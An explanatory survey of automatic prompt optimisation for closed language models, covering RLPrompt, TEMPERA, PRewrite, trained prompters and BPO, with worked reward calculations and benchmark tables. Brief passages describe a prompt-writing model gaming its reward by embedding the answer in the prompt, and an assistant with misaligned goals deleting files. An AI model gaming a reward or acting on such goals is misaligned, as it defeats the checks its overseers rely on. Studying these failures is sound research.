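# Automatic prompt optimisation for steering closed language models: methods, readability of the edits, and cost

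## What does it mean to steer a closed model through its prompt alone?

A large language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text. Small changes of wording in the prompt can change the output a good deal, so people who build on these models spend hours rewording instructions and checking the results. Automatic prompt optimisation gives that job to an algorithm, a prompt optimiser, which proposes new wordings, runs the model being steered (the target model) on them, scores the outputs and keeps the wordings that score better. This process changes the target model's instructions but not the model itself.

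Steering through the prompt works on any language model, but it matters most for closed models, which a company offers only through an interface, because people outside the company have few other ways to change how the model behaves.

### What goes in, what comes out and what stays hidden

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For Anthropic's Claude models, a token is about 3.5 English characters according to the company's *Glossary*, so a 700-character instruction is about 200 tokens. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. Software draws one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

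The model's weights are the numbers that determine those probabilities, and a large model has billions of them. Training sets the weights using gradients, which measure how much the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly. The training program then adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the error. Fine-tuning continues this process on new data, so it requires access to the weights, which are needed to compute the gradients.

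A prompt to a chat model usually has two parts. The system prompt holds standing instructions and context from whoever built the application, and the user prompt is the request itself. OpenAI uses the words a little differently. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public document on how its models should behave, "system" messages come from OpenAI, and the application builder writes "developer" messages. The distinction has consequences, because the document ranks OpenAI's own rules above the developer's instructions and the developer's above the user's. An optimiser that rewrites the developer message therefore works with more authority than one that rewrites the user's request, and neither should be able to override OpenAI's rules. (Should: OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully match the document.)

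A closed model returns text. Some interfaces also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These help an optimiser detect improvements that the text may not show. If a new prompt raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 45%, the prompt has improved, even though the visible answer may still be wrong. But log probabilities aren't always available. On OpenAI's developer forum, one user in the thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* posted a working request for the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4.1 nano, a small model of 2025. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reproduces an error message that developers can expect from some newer models, which says that log probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". An optimiser that has to work on any closed model should therefore be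 able to work from text alone.

The company keeps the weights, the gradients and some of the text to itself. OpenAI may add system messages that developers never see, and some of its models reason in a hidden chain of thought, of which developers see at most a summary. The outputs are also slightly unstable. Anthropic warns that identical inputs can produce different outputs even with the randomness setting at zero, so the same prompt can score differently on different days.

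Some companies will fine-tune a private copy of a closed model on data the customer uploads, without handing over the weights, but this option is becoming less available. On 7 May 2026 OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days. The remaining customers have until January 2027, according to the software company Tessl. Tessl also reports that enterprise customers can still fine-tune Gemini through Google's cloud and Claude through Amazon's. Anthropic's own interface does not offer fine-tuning. Most people who use these models can therefore steer them only through the prompt.

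### Why not use an open model instead?

Some developers release open weights, which *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines as trained weights that anyone can download and run. Anyone who can do that can also fine-tune them. But the strongest models are closed.

On 3 December 2026, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. For each open model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score on an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 368. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept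 private, so the true lag could be longer.

Other measures give somewhat larger gaps. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks written after January 2025, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. If the difference between public and private benchmarks persists, three months is a somewhat low estimate.

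Three months is still not long, and for many jobs a fine-tuned open model will be the better choice. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared training a model with steering it from outside, using the same open model for both. The task was translation from Kalamang, a language with very few written sources. On a measure of similarity to the correct translation, the unmodified model scored 31.2, rising to 39.0 when a second model wrote advice into its prompt and 42.4 when its own weights were trained. Steering through the prompt thus achieved about 70% of the gain from training. That makes it worthwhile when the target model can't be trained, but gives little reason to avoid training when it's possible.

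### The basic loop

Prompt optimisers use very different methods, but nearly all of them run the same loop. They start from a seed prompt, propose one or more changed versions (candidates), score each on the target model, select the best, and repeat. In *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) define the goal as finding the prompt P that maximises the average of g(f(P(x)), y) over a set of examples, where f is the target model, x is an input, y is the correct answer, and g is a function that scores an output against the correct answer. The formula uses only the model's outputs, not its internals, so the loop works on a closed model.

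Suppose a shop wants to sort customers' emails into "refund", "delivery" and "other". The seed prompt is "Sort this email into refund, delivery or other." With this prompt, the target model gets six of ten hand-labelled emails right. Three of the four misses are from customers who want their money back for a late parcel, and the model has labelled all three "delivery". The optimiser proposes adding one sentence: "If the customer asks for money back, answer refund, whatever the reason."

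| Kind of email | Number | Right with the seed prompt | Right with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late parcel, customer wants money back | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Late parcel, customer wants only the parcel | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Plain refund request | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Anything else | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 8 |

The new score of eight is higher than the old score of six, so the optimiser keeps the edit and starts the next round from the edited prompt. But the model now gets wrong an email it used to handle correctly, perhaps one from a customer who wrote that she did *not* want her money back. Edits often cause new errors like this, and an average score doesn't show them.

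The score of eight out of ten is weak evidence that the edit helped. Four answers changed, three for the better. If the edit had no real effect and each change were a coin toss, three or more of the four would still be improvements 31% of the time. A high score is even weaker evidence when it comes from a search over many prompts. Suppose an optimiser tries twenty candidates, each of which would get 60% of all emails right in the long run. If their scores are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one of them gets eight or more out of ten by luck.

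For this reason, careful experimenters divide their examples three ways. Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *Explore More, Validate Less*, use training examples for feedback on what went wrong, a validation set to choose between candidates, and separate test examples to measure the chosen prompt. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same division in a simple version of the loop. The optimiser runs the current prompt on the training examples, collects the wrong answers, and gives them to a language model along with the prompt. That model writes revised versions, and the optimiser keeps the one with the best validation score. The experimenters allowed three rounds, on 100 to 300 examples split evenly between training and validation, and used the test set once, at the end.

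### Reward, policy and reinforcement learning

The reward is the number that an optimiser is designed to raise. For the emails, it is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. A reward can also take values in between. In one of Asawa and colleagues' tasks, the model wrote reviews for users who each had a preferred length, and the reward fell from 1 towards 0 as the review's length moved away from the user's preference.

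A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions. A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts and receives a reward, and the training program adjusts the policy's weights to make actions with higher rewards more likely.

Prompt optimisation never changes the target model's weights. The policy being trained is a second, usually much smaller model, the prompter, whose weights the experimenter can access. In the set-up of Asawa and colleagues, the prompter samples several pieces of advice for an input, the closed model answers once with each, and a scoring program grades the answers. The grades are then used to update the prompter. The closed model only produces the answers to be graded, so no gradient has to pass through it. RLPrompt, an early method, similarly trains a policy to write a prompt token by token.

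Many optimisers train nothing. The email example needed only something that could suggest an edit, not a policy in this sense. GEPA, a widely used optimiser, has a language model read the target's failures and propose a rewrite of the prompt.

### Prompts made of text and prompts made of numbers

A language model first turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. A soft prompt supplies vectors directly instead of tokens. Li and colleagues describe it as a short row of learnable vectors placed before the vectors of the actual input. Training uses gradients to adjust the learnable vectors while the model's weights stay fixed. The resulting vectors need not correspond to any word.

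Soft prompts are convenient to optimise because they are made of numbers, which can be adjusted in small steps, unlike words. But they need a way to feed vectors into the model and get gradients out, and a closed model's interface provides neither. Mistral's *Concept Deep Dive* rules them out for models behind an interface for this reason. InstructZero, a method that Zhou and Cheng summarise, works around this by searching over soft prompts for an *open* model, having that model turn each one into an instruction in ordinary text, and trying the instruction on the closed model.

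The search therefore has to take place among strings of tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token prompts. An optimiser can try only a tiny fraction of them, so most of the ingenuity in this field goes into choosing which ones to try.

### One prompt for the task, or one for every input

The shop's improved prompt is fixed. The optimiser finds it once, and every later email gets the same instructions. The alternative is a dynamic prompt, which a prompter writes anew for each input. In *Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) train a model that rewrites each user's request before the target model receives it. Asawa and colleagues instead add advice to the unchanged request.

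A dynamic prompt can work better than a fixed one, most clearly when users want different things. In review-writing tasks, Asawa and colleagues found that fixed prompts from GEPA barely improved on no optimisation, while their trained prompter came close to the maximum reward. The prompter still did better than a fixed prompt that listed every user's preferences, so the gap was not due only to missing information. Apparently it helps the target model to see only the current user's preferences.

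The results on reasoning are more mixed. On a set of tax calculations, a prompter trained with the small model GPT-4.1 mini raised the much stronger GPT-5.2 from 67.2% to 85.6% correct. The gain is large, but it was measured on 25 test problems from the easiest level of the benchmark. Before training, the prompter's advice lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score from 64.8% to 52.0%. On general mathematics problems, a trained prompter made no significant difference because its advice added no information that the target model lacked.

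Dynamic prompts require extra computation on every use because the prompter has to run each time. A person also has no single text to check before the system goes live.

### What "aligned" means in these papers

Many of these papers claim to improve alignment, but what that means depends on how they measure it. Cheng and colleagues use language models (GPT-4 and Claude) to judge between the answers to the original and rewritten requests, and count how often each answer wins. *Align-Pro* (Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) also counts wins, with GPT-4 as the judge, and reports the average score from a preference model.

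A preference model learns from pairs of answers in which a person, or sometimes another AI system, has marked the better one. It gives each answer a score, and under the usual formula the difference between two scores determines the probability that a labeller prefers the first answer. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives 73%. The scores predict only which answer a labeller would pick.

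Alignment in the broader sense concerns what a system is trying to do. OpenAI lists "misaligned goals" among the risks of its models and gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user asks for a tidy desktop. A higher win rate on single answers is weak evidence about that kind of failure, because an answer can win by being longer or better organised. The prompt also leaves the target's weights unchanged, so any tendencies in them remain when the prompt is removed. The win rate partly covers safety, since Trivedi and colleagues had their judge consider harmlessness along with helpfulness, accuracy, creativity and level of detail. But the judge combines these into one verdict, so a prompt can win on detail alone.

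## How does a policy write a prompt one token at a time?

An optimiser can try only a small fraction of the possible token strings, so it has to learn from each one it tries. *RLPROMPT* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained a small model to write prompts one token at a time, using the score each prompt received. Later optimisers replaced the small model with a full language model, which also writes one token at a time but learns from more than a score.

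### A prompt as a series of choices

In RLPrompt, the state is the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The policy receives a reward only when the prompt is complete, so it makes five choices for a five-token prompt before getting a single score.

Since tokens can't be adjusted in small steps, Deng and colleagues optimise probabilities instead. A prompter with trainable weights θ gives a prompt of T tokens, z₁ to z_T, the probability

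π(z₁) × π(z₂ | z₁) × … × π(z_T | z₁, …, z_{T−1}),

and training adjusts θ to raise the expected reward of the prompts it produces. These probabilities do change smoothly with θ.

The prompter is mostly an existing model, distilGPT-2, whose 82 million weights are frozen. distilGPT-2 turns the unfinished prompt into a vector, a small added network alters that vector, and distilGPT-2's output layer converts the result into probabilities for the next token. Only the added network is trained. It has one hidden layer and 3.1 million weights, about 4% as many as distilGPT-2. During training, the prompter samples each token from the 256 most probable. After training, it always takes the most probable token, which produces one fixed prompt, so the network is no longer needed. *RPS* (2026), a method for drawing information out of users, still uses this design, with the same kind of small network on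 a frozen Qwen model with half a billion weights.

### Two ways the reward can mislead

A prompt's reward depends partly on how easy the input is. Deng and colleagues tested RLPrompt on style transfer, for example turning a negative restaurant review into a positive one with the same content. Almost any prompt earns a high reward on "The food is disgusting", which needs only one new word, while even an excellent prompt may earn a low reward on a long, mixed review. Training on raw rewards would therefore reinforce mediocre prompts that happened to be paired with easy sentences.

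To prevent this, the optimiser tries several prompts on the same input and converts each reward to a z-score by subtracting the average reward for that input and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose four prompts earn 80, 84, 88 and 92 on an easy sentence and 20, 24, 28 and 32 on a hard one. The best prompt gets a z-score of about 1.3 in both cases. Without z-scores, training collapsed easily, and Deng and colleagues had to retune the reward scale by hand to get usable results for comparison.

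The other failure occurs in classification, where the target model fills in a missing word after a review and the optimiser reads the probabilities of label words such as "great" and "terrible". The obvious reward, the probability of the right label, can favour a useless prompt. Suppose one prompt makes the model put 90% on "great" and 5% on "terrible" whatever the review. If half the reviews are positive, its average reward is 47.5%. A second prompt gets every review right, but its reward is only 30% because the model puts 30% on the right label, 10% on the wrong one and the rest on other words.

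Deng and colleagues' piecewise reward subtracts the probability of the strongest wrong label from that of the right label, then multiplies the gap by 200 if the answer is correct and by 180 if it is wrong. The useless prompt now averages 8.5 and the good one 40. Nearly all of this difference comes from the subtraction, since the two multipliers are close. But when Deng and colleagues removed the piecewise component in tests on a smaller target model, training found strong prompts less consistently across random seeds.

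### One update, step by step

RLPrompt trains its prompter with soft Q-learning. *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data* (Guo, Tan and colleagues, 2021) had adapted this method for generating text, including prompts that steer a model towards a topic. Soft Q-learning maximises the reward plus a bonus for randomness, so the prompter keeps trying different tokens.

Suppose a film-review task has 32 training examples and the prompter writes "Absolutely VERY absolute VERY absolute". (Deng and colleagues assembled this prompt from words that recurred in their learned prompts, and it scored 92.7% when they tested it.) The target model labels all 32 reviews using the prompt. The optimiser then averages the 32 rewards and rescales the result against the other 15 prompts in the batch, giving a reward of, say, 3.

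The optimiser then checks every position in the prompt. Under the optimal policy, the log probabilities of the remaining tokens add up to the final reward minus the value of the unfinished prompt. A slowly updated copy of the prompter estimates this value, which is the reward and randomness bonus still to come. The update makes the remaining tokens more probable if the sum is too low and less probable if it is too high. The example below uses invented log probabilities and values and ignores discounting.

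| Token | Log probability | Sum from here to the end | Estimated value before this token | Error (3 − sum − value) | Total push on this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolutely | −4 | −17 | 18 | +2 | +2 |
| VERY | −3 | −13 | 15 | +1 | +3 |
| absolute | −5 | −10 | 12 | +1 | +4 |
| VERY | −2 | −5 | 9 | −1 | +3 |
| absolute | −3 | −3 | 6 | 0 | +3 |

The last column adds the errors at the token's own position and all earlier positions, because the sum behind each of those errors includes the token. All five tokens become more probable, and their competitors at each position become less probable because probabilities must add to one. The second "VERY" gets a push of +3 even though the error at its own position is negative.

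Guo and colleagues combine this with a one-step version that compares the values before and after a single token. For the second "VERY" it gives 6 − 9 + 2 = −1, which pushes in the other direction. The one-step version is more specific, but it relies on estimated values for every token except the last, and these estimates are poor early in training. The version in the table uses the real reward at every position. RLPrompt repeats the update 12,000 times for five-token prompts, with 16 prompts in each batch, and checks the validation examples every ten steps.

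### How well did it work?

The main RLPrompt experiments used RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model that fills in missing words, with 16 training examples per class and another 16 per class for validation. Over seven datasets of reviews and news, RLPrompt's five-token prompts averaged 75.8% accuracy, compared with 68.6% for hand-written prompts and 69.5% for fine-tuning RoBERTa.

RLPrompt's five-word prompts beat fine-tuning the whole model on average across seven datasets, but that result depends on the choice of datasets. An appendix to *RLPROMPT* reports four more, two of which have at least ten classes and so come with more training examples. On these four, fine-tuning averaged 84.1% and RLPrompt 68.0%. Over all eleven datasets, fine-tuning leads by 74.8% to 73.0%. RLPrompt's advantage over hand-written prompts depends much less on the choice of datasets, since hand-written prompts averaged only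 40.2% on the additional four.

Hand-written prompts were more competitive on style transfer. With GPT-2-xl as the target model, the learned prompts averaged 61.4 on a combined measure of content, style and fluency, while three hand-written prompts averaged 53.4. But the best of the three scored 62.3, so a person who tried all three and kept the best would have done as well as the optimiser.

Deng and colleagues present RLPrompt as suitable for models behind an interface, because it needs no gradients. But its classification reward needs label probabilities, which many closed models don't supply. Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface ignores requests for log probabilities. According to a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, those two models return them when the developer switches reasoning off, but return an empty list if the developer also asks for output in a fixed format. Without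 probabilities, the optimiser can still count right answers, but 32 examples allow only 33 possible scores, so many prompts will tie and the policy will learn nothing from comparing them. The style-transfer reward doesn't need these probabilities, because separate models compute it from the output text.

### Which token earned the reward?

The conflicting pushes on "VERY" are a small example of the credit assignment problem, which is to work out how much each of several actions contributed to a single reward. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of this problem in language models, defines a token's credit as the difference in expected reward between continuing the same unfinished text with that token and continuing it with an alternative.

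An experimenter could compare two tokens directly by completing the prompt several times with each one and running the target model on every completed prompt, over all the training examples. Repeating this at every position would multiply the computation many times over.

A token's credit also depends on the tokens around it. Deng and colleagues tested some short prompts on film reviews with two target models. With RoBERTa-large, "Absolutely" alone gave 91.7% accuracy and "Absolutely Absolutely" gave 89.2%. With GPT-2-large, the repetition lowered accuracy much more, from 87.8% to 72.3%. The prompter therefore has to learn which combinations work for a particular target model, using scores that don't show which combinations helped.

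Most recent prompters use a simpler learning rule than RLPrompt's, called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). It samples a group of outputs, compares each reward with the group's average, and gives every token in an output the same credit. If a candidate of 100 tokens scores 70% when its group averages 60%, the update makes all 100 tokens more probable, including those in any harmful sentence. The harmful sentence becomes less probable only if, over many groups, prompts that contain it tend to score worse than prompts without it. Zhang calls this "a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter trajectories", and prompts are short compared with the tens of thousands of tokens a model may write on a hard mathematics problem. But if a prompter reasons before it writes, its reasoning tokens share the same credit too.

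Giving every token the same credit is a bigger problem when several rewards are added together. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) tested a method that works out which tokens each reward depends on and credits mainly those. With all six models, it did better on average in each of the three tasks than a method that used the same rewards but credited every token equally. The tasks included writing database queries and calling software tools, but not writing prompts, so the gain may not carry over. Some prompters do train on a sum of rewards, though. The one in *PRL* (2025), for example, receives one reward for correct formatting and another for the target model's answers, and only a few of its tokens relate to formatting.

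### Editing a prompt instead of writing one

TEMPERA avoids part of the problem by starting from a complete prompt. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *TEMPERA*, begin with an instruction that a person wrote, a few worked examples and a set of label words. At each step the policy picks one edit:

- swap two phrases of the instruction, delete a phrase or repeat one;
- reorder the worked examples, or exchange one for another from a pool;
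- change the label words, for instance from "positive" and "negative" to "great" and "terrible".

An instruction of eight phrases allows 28 swaps, 8 deletions and 8 additions. With the example and label edits, the policy has perhaps a hundred options at each step, whereas RLPrompt has a whole vocabulary. Most of the edits also preserve the instruction's meaning.

The prompt is complete after every edit, so the optimiser can score it each time. The reward for a step is the new score minus the old one. If three edits take the score from 10 to 14, then to 13, then to 20, they earn +4, −1 and +7. The rewards add up to the total improvement of 10, so training still favours the best final prompt, but the policy also gets immediate feedback that the second edit lowered the score. This feedback is imperfect, because the second edit may have made the third possible, but it is much more informative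 than a single score at the end. The policy could also get stuck making an edit and undoing it, so Zhang and colleagues include its past edits among its inputs.

TEMPERA edits the prompt separately for each input, even after training, when the correct answers are not available. On news classification, accuracy was 76.9% with a hand-written prompt, 81.3% when TEMPERA used the same edited prompt for every article, and 84.3% when it edited the prompt for each article. On film reviews, per-input editing made almost no difference (92.0% without it, 91.9% with it). Using a single edited prompt therefore accounted for more than half of the gain on news and all of it on film reviews.

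Zhang and colleagues report that TEMPERA is more accurate than RLPrompt on four of five datasets, by as much as eight points on news. However, their RLPrompt figures are close to what Deng and colleagues reported for two-token prompts. Compared with the published five-token results, TEMPERA is more accurate on three datasets and less accurate on two, and it averages 89.8% to RLPrompt's 88.9%.

TEMPERA is less suited to closed models than RLPrompt. Both need label probabilities to compute the reward, but TEMPERA's policy also takes as input the target model's hidden states, the internal vectors from its last layer. No ordinary interface to a closed model provides these vectors.

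### Training a full language model to rewrite

A large language model can already write sensible instructions without further training, so *PRewrite* (Kong, Amba Hombaiah and colleagues, 2024) uses one to rewrite prompts. It gives Google's PaLM 2-S a seed prompt and a general request to rewrite it. A frozen target model, treated as reachable only through an interface, then does the task with the rewritten prompt. The reward is the usual measure for the task, such as the share of correct answers. Training then updates all of PaLM 2-S's weights to increase this reward, rather than training only a small added network.

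As in RLPrompt, the state is the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token, which can be any in the vocabulary. The prompter is trained with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), in which a second network estimates the value of the unfinished text, so different tokens can receive different credit. A penalty lowers the reward as the prompter's token probabilities move away from those of the original PaLM 2-S. Kong and colleagues say this penalty and the prompter's strength explain why their prompts are readable while RLPrompt's are often gibberish.

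After training, the prompter can either write one prompt, taking the most probable token each time, or write ten at random and keep the one that does best on validation examples. The second option was slightly better on all four datasets. With PaLM 2-S also serving as the target model, it gave these results:

| Task | Seed prompt | PRewrite, best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 96.3 | 96.6 |
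| News topics | 76.9 | 85.2 |
| Factual questions (exact match) | 24.1 | 30.2 |
| School mathematics | 29.9 | 53.6 |

The large gain in mathematics was due in large part to a poor seed prompt, which was little more than the word "SOLUTION". PRewrite turned it into "Solve the problem by following the steps in the SOLUTION." With the larger PaLM 2-L as the target, accuracy on the same problems rose from 37.0% to 83.8%. Promptbreeder, which searches for prompts without training any weights, had already reached 83.9% with that model, so reinforcement learning matched a good search here but didn't improve on it.

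PRewrite produces one prompt for the whole task. A language model can also write a new prompt for every input, but then it could solve the problem itself and put the answer in the prompt. The target model would only have to copy the answer, and the prompt-writing model would earn full reward without learning anything about prompting. *GPS* (2025) addresses this by having another frozen model check each prompt for the answer during training.

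### Adding critiques to the score

PRewrite's prompter receives each prompt's score, such as 48% or 52%, but not the target model's mistakes, so it has to work out by trial and error why one prompt scores higher than another. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (Sayana, Todi and Jash, 2026), a Google Research paper, adds written criticism. Its prompter is Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and its frozen target model is the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash.

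The addition is an experience buffer, a store of earlier prompts with their scores and critiques. A training step goes as follows.

1. The optimiser draws some entries from the buffer and shows them to the prompter, along with a description of the task if the prompter is handling several.
2. The prompter writes several candidates.
3. The target model runs with each candidate on a sample of problems, and the optimiser computes the average reward.
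4. A feedback model compares the target's answers with the correct ones and describes in words what went wrong.
5. Candidates whose reward is within a set margin of the best in the batch go into the buffer with their critiques.
6. GRPO updates the prompter's weights from the rewards.

A critique can suggest which instruction to add to a prompt, for example by noting that the target model relied on a faulty step in the problem. A single reward, such as 0.6, can't do this because it applies equally to every sentence of the prompt. The critiques change the prompter's input but don't enter the gradient, and every token in the resulting prompt still shares one reward.

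| Task | Seed prompt | GEPA | Trained prompter | Buffer used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in bracket matching | 63.3% | 79.2% | 91.3% | Yes |
| Working out what pronouns refer to | 57.1% | 63.9% | 65.4% | Yes |
| Working out who is lying | 52.5% | 67.5% | 90.1% | No |
| Retail customer service with tools | 73.9% | 82.6% | 91.3% | No |
| Airline customer service with tools | 65.3% | 79.2% | 83.3% | No |

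The trained prompter beat GEPA on all five tasks, but the test sets were small. The bracket and lying tasks each had fewer than 50 test problems. The pronoun task had even fewer, so the prompter's 1.5-point lead over GEPA there could easily be chance. The retail scores correspond to 17, 19 and 21 successes out of 23, which suggests that the lead over GEPA on that task may come from just two customers. The customer-service tasks were also simplified so that the first message contained everything the model needed to know.

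Three of the five results, including the largest gain, came without the buffer, so reinforcement learning on the plain score accounts for most of the improvement. The buffer mainly shortened training. With it, training on the bracket task converged after 102 steps instead of 195, and the final score was 91.3% instead of 88.7%. On pronouns, training took 75 steps instead of 180, with a similar increase in the final score. Each step with the buffer also involves writing critiques, so the reduction in model calls is smaller than the reduction in steps.

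The prompter learned to write for one target model, and its prompts helped other models less. On the bracket task, they raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 28 points, but the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro's by only 7.5 and the weaker Flash-Lite's by 5. Sayana and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability to carry out the procedures in these prompts, which might explain the small gain for Flash-Lite but not for Pro. Flash with the learned prompt scored 91%, compared with 72.5% for Pro with its ordinary prompt.

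*RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) describes a more recent prompter that learns directly from the target model's answers, without a critic. The prompter, a nine-billion-weight Qwen model, receives ten questions, the target model's answers and whether each answer was right. It writes one prompt for the whole task, and its reward is the target model's accuracy on the same ten questions. The target model got many questions right or wrong whatever the prompt, so every candidate prompt earned the same reward on them and GRPO had no differences to learn from. Singhal and colleagues filtered these questions out, which cut some training sets by up to half.

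On a set of puzzles, the target model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, scored 51.6% with instructions from the small trained prompter. It scored 44.8% with instructions from GPT-5.6 Sol, a far larger model with no special training in prompting, and 41.4% with those from Claude Opus 5. The trained prompter also did better on a set of hard reasoning problems. On block-stacking plans, the target model scored 46.6% with the trained prompter's instructions and 58.1% with Claude Opus 5's, and GEPA also did better than the trained prompter.

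Singhal and colleagues then had the puzzle-trained prompter write prompts for models it had not trained with, giving it ten of each new model's own answers first. Its prompts raised scores by 12.3 points on average for gpt-oss-120b, a larger model from the same family as the training target. For three closed models, the average changes were +1.2 (GPT-5 nano), −2.7 (GPT-5.4 nano) and −1.7 (Claude Haiku 4.5). On these figures, a prompter trained against a cheap open model doesn't work reliably on closed ones, although this approach would save many paid calls. Training the prompter on the closed model's own answers is safer, but it means paying for those answers.

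## Can rewriting each request bring a frozen model closer to what people prefer?

In Black-Box Prompt Optimization (BPO), Cheng and colleagues train a model to rewrite each user's request, using pairs of answers that people or AI systems have already compared. This requires no answers from the target model during training.

### Learning to rewrite from preferred answers

Every training example begins with a request and two answers to it, one preferred and one rejected. Cheng and colleagues used 14,395 examples from four public datasets. In three of the datasets, people compared or rated the answers. The fourth supplied 5,000 examples, about a third of the total. In that dataset, GPT-4 compared its own answers with those of the older text-davinci-003, and Cheng and colleagues kept only the cases where it chose its own.

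The rest of the procedure has four steps.

1. ChatGPT reads the request and both answers, and compares the answers for correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness.
2. ChatGPT rewrites the request so that a model would be more likely to give something like the preferred answer. Its instructions are to keep everything in the original request, not to answer it, and not to add detailed constraints copied from the preferred answer.
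3. Simple rules remove faulty rewrites, such as those in the wrong format.
4. Llama-2-7B-chat, an open model with seven billion weights, trains on the resulting pairs of original and rewritten requests.

Step 4 trains the prompter to imitate ChatGPT's rewrite by making each of its tokens more probable, without using a reward. The prompter's only input is the original request, so it has to predict what people would want in an answer. It rewrites "Tell Me About Harry Potter" as a request for a detailed overview of the franchise that covers its origins, main characters, world-building and themes, and "How to hot wire a car" as a question about car security measures.

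Since the target model plays no part in training, the same prompter can work with any target.

### How often did the rewritten requests win?

Cheng and colleagues tested BPO on 732 requests from four sets. For each request, the judge saw the answers to the original and rewritten versions in random order.

| Target model | Gain, GPT-4 as judge | Gain, Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | +22.0 | +19.3 |
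| text-bison (Google) | +20.5 | +14.3 |
| claude-instant-1.2 | +12.9 | +8.5 |
| gpt-4 | +10.1 | +9.2 |
| claude-2 | +8.8 | +7.1 |

Each gain is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, averaged over the four sets. This makes the gains look larger than they are. If a tie counts as half a win, the rewritten request won 61% of the time for gpt-3.5-turbo, 55% for gpt-4 and 54% for claude-2.

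For gpt-4, most of the gain came from one set, Dolly Eval, where the rewritten requests won 51% of comparisons and lost 23%. On the other three sets combined, they won about 211 comparisons and lost 193, a difference that could easily be chance. The two judges agreed, which is reassuring, but GPT-4 isn't a neutral judge because a third of the training examples came from its preferences.

The preferred and rejected answers seem to have helped. When Cheng and colleagues asked gpt-3.5-turbo to improve the requests without any examples of what people prefer, the gain with gpt-3.5-turbo as the target was 4.6 points instead of 22.0. On one set of 252 expert-written requests, these rewrites lost 55.6% of comparisons and won 36.9%.

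Rewriting each request also did better than searching for one fixed instruction. To find the fixed instructions, Cheng and colleagues used OPRO, which has a language model propose new instructions based on the scores of earlier ones. They ran it separately on eight categories of request, and it did worse than no optimisation in more than half of them. For summarisation, one of OPRO's final instructions was to give the advantages and disadvantages "of this technique", which makes no sense for most texts.

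### Rewriting compared with retraining

Cheng and colleagues write that BPO can outperform PPO and DPO, two methods of retraining a model on preferences. PPO, which also trained PRewrite's prompter, here adjusts the target's own weights to raise its score from a preference model. DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) adjusts the target's weights without a preference model, making preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones.

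The experiment used Vicuna, an open model, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Comparison | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|
| BPO against the original model | +18.5 | +13.1 |
| PPO against the original model | +7.0 | +8.7 |
| DPO against the original model | +20.4 | +18.1 |
| BPO against PPO | +13.8 | +7.9 |
| BPO against DPO | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| BPO and DPO together against the original model | +29.1 | +32.9 |

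BPO clearly beat PPO but only tied with DPO. The PPO result may understate what PPO can do, because Cheng and colleagues ran it for a single pass over the data with a library's recommended settings. A tie with DPO is still a good result for a method that doesn't change the target model's weights. BPO and DPO also worked well together, so they probably improve partly different things.

Rewriting can also produce data for retraining a model, which then no longer needs the prompter. Cheng and colleagues rewrote the 52,000 instructions in Alpaca, a public training set, had text-davinci-003 answer the new versions, and trained two Llama models on the results. Compared with the same models trained on the original Alpaca data, the 7B model gained 26.7 points and the 13B model 53.8.

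### Longer answers and added requirements

BPO's rewrites often ask for more detail, explanations or examples, so they may win partly because they produce longer answers. GPT-4 was instructed to ignore length, but also to consider depth and level of detail, which are hard to separate from length.

*PAS* (Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested BPO's prompter on six target models using AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-hard, a set of more difficult requests. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a judge compares each model's answers with those of GPT-4-1106-preview. The benchmark has a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which estimates how often the model would win if the answers were equally long. The table shows how many points BPO added to or subtracted from each score.

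| Target model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled | Arena-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo (April 2024) | +8.5 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4-1106-preview | +5.2 | +2.9 | −0.2 |
| GPT-4-0613 | +3.8 | +3.9 | +0.7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | +1.1 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
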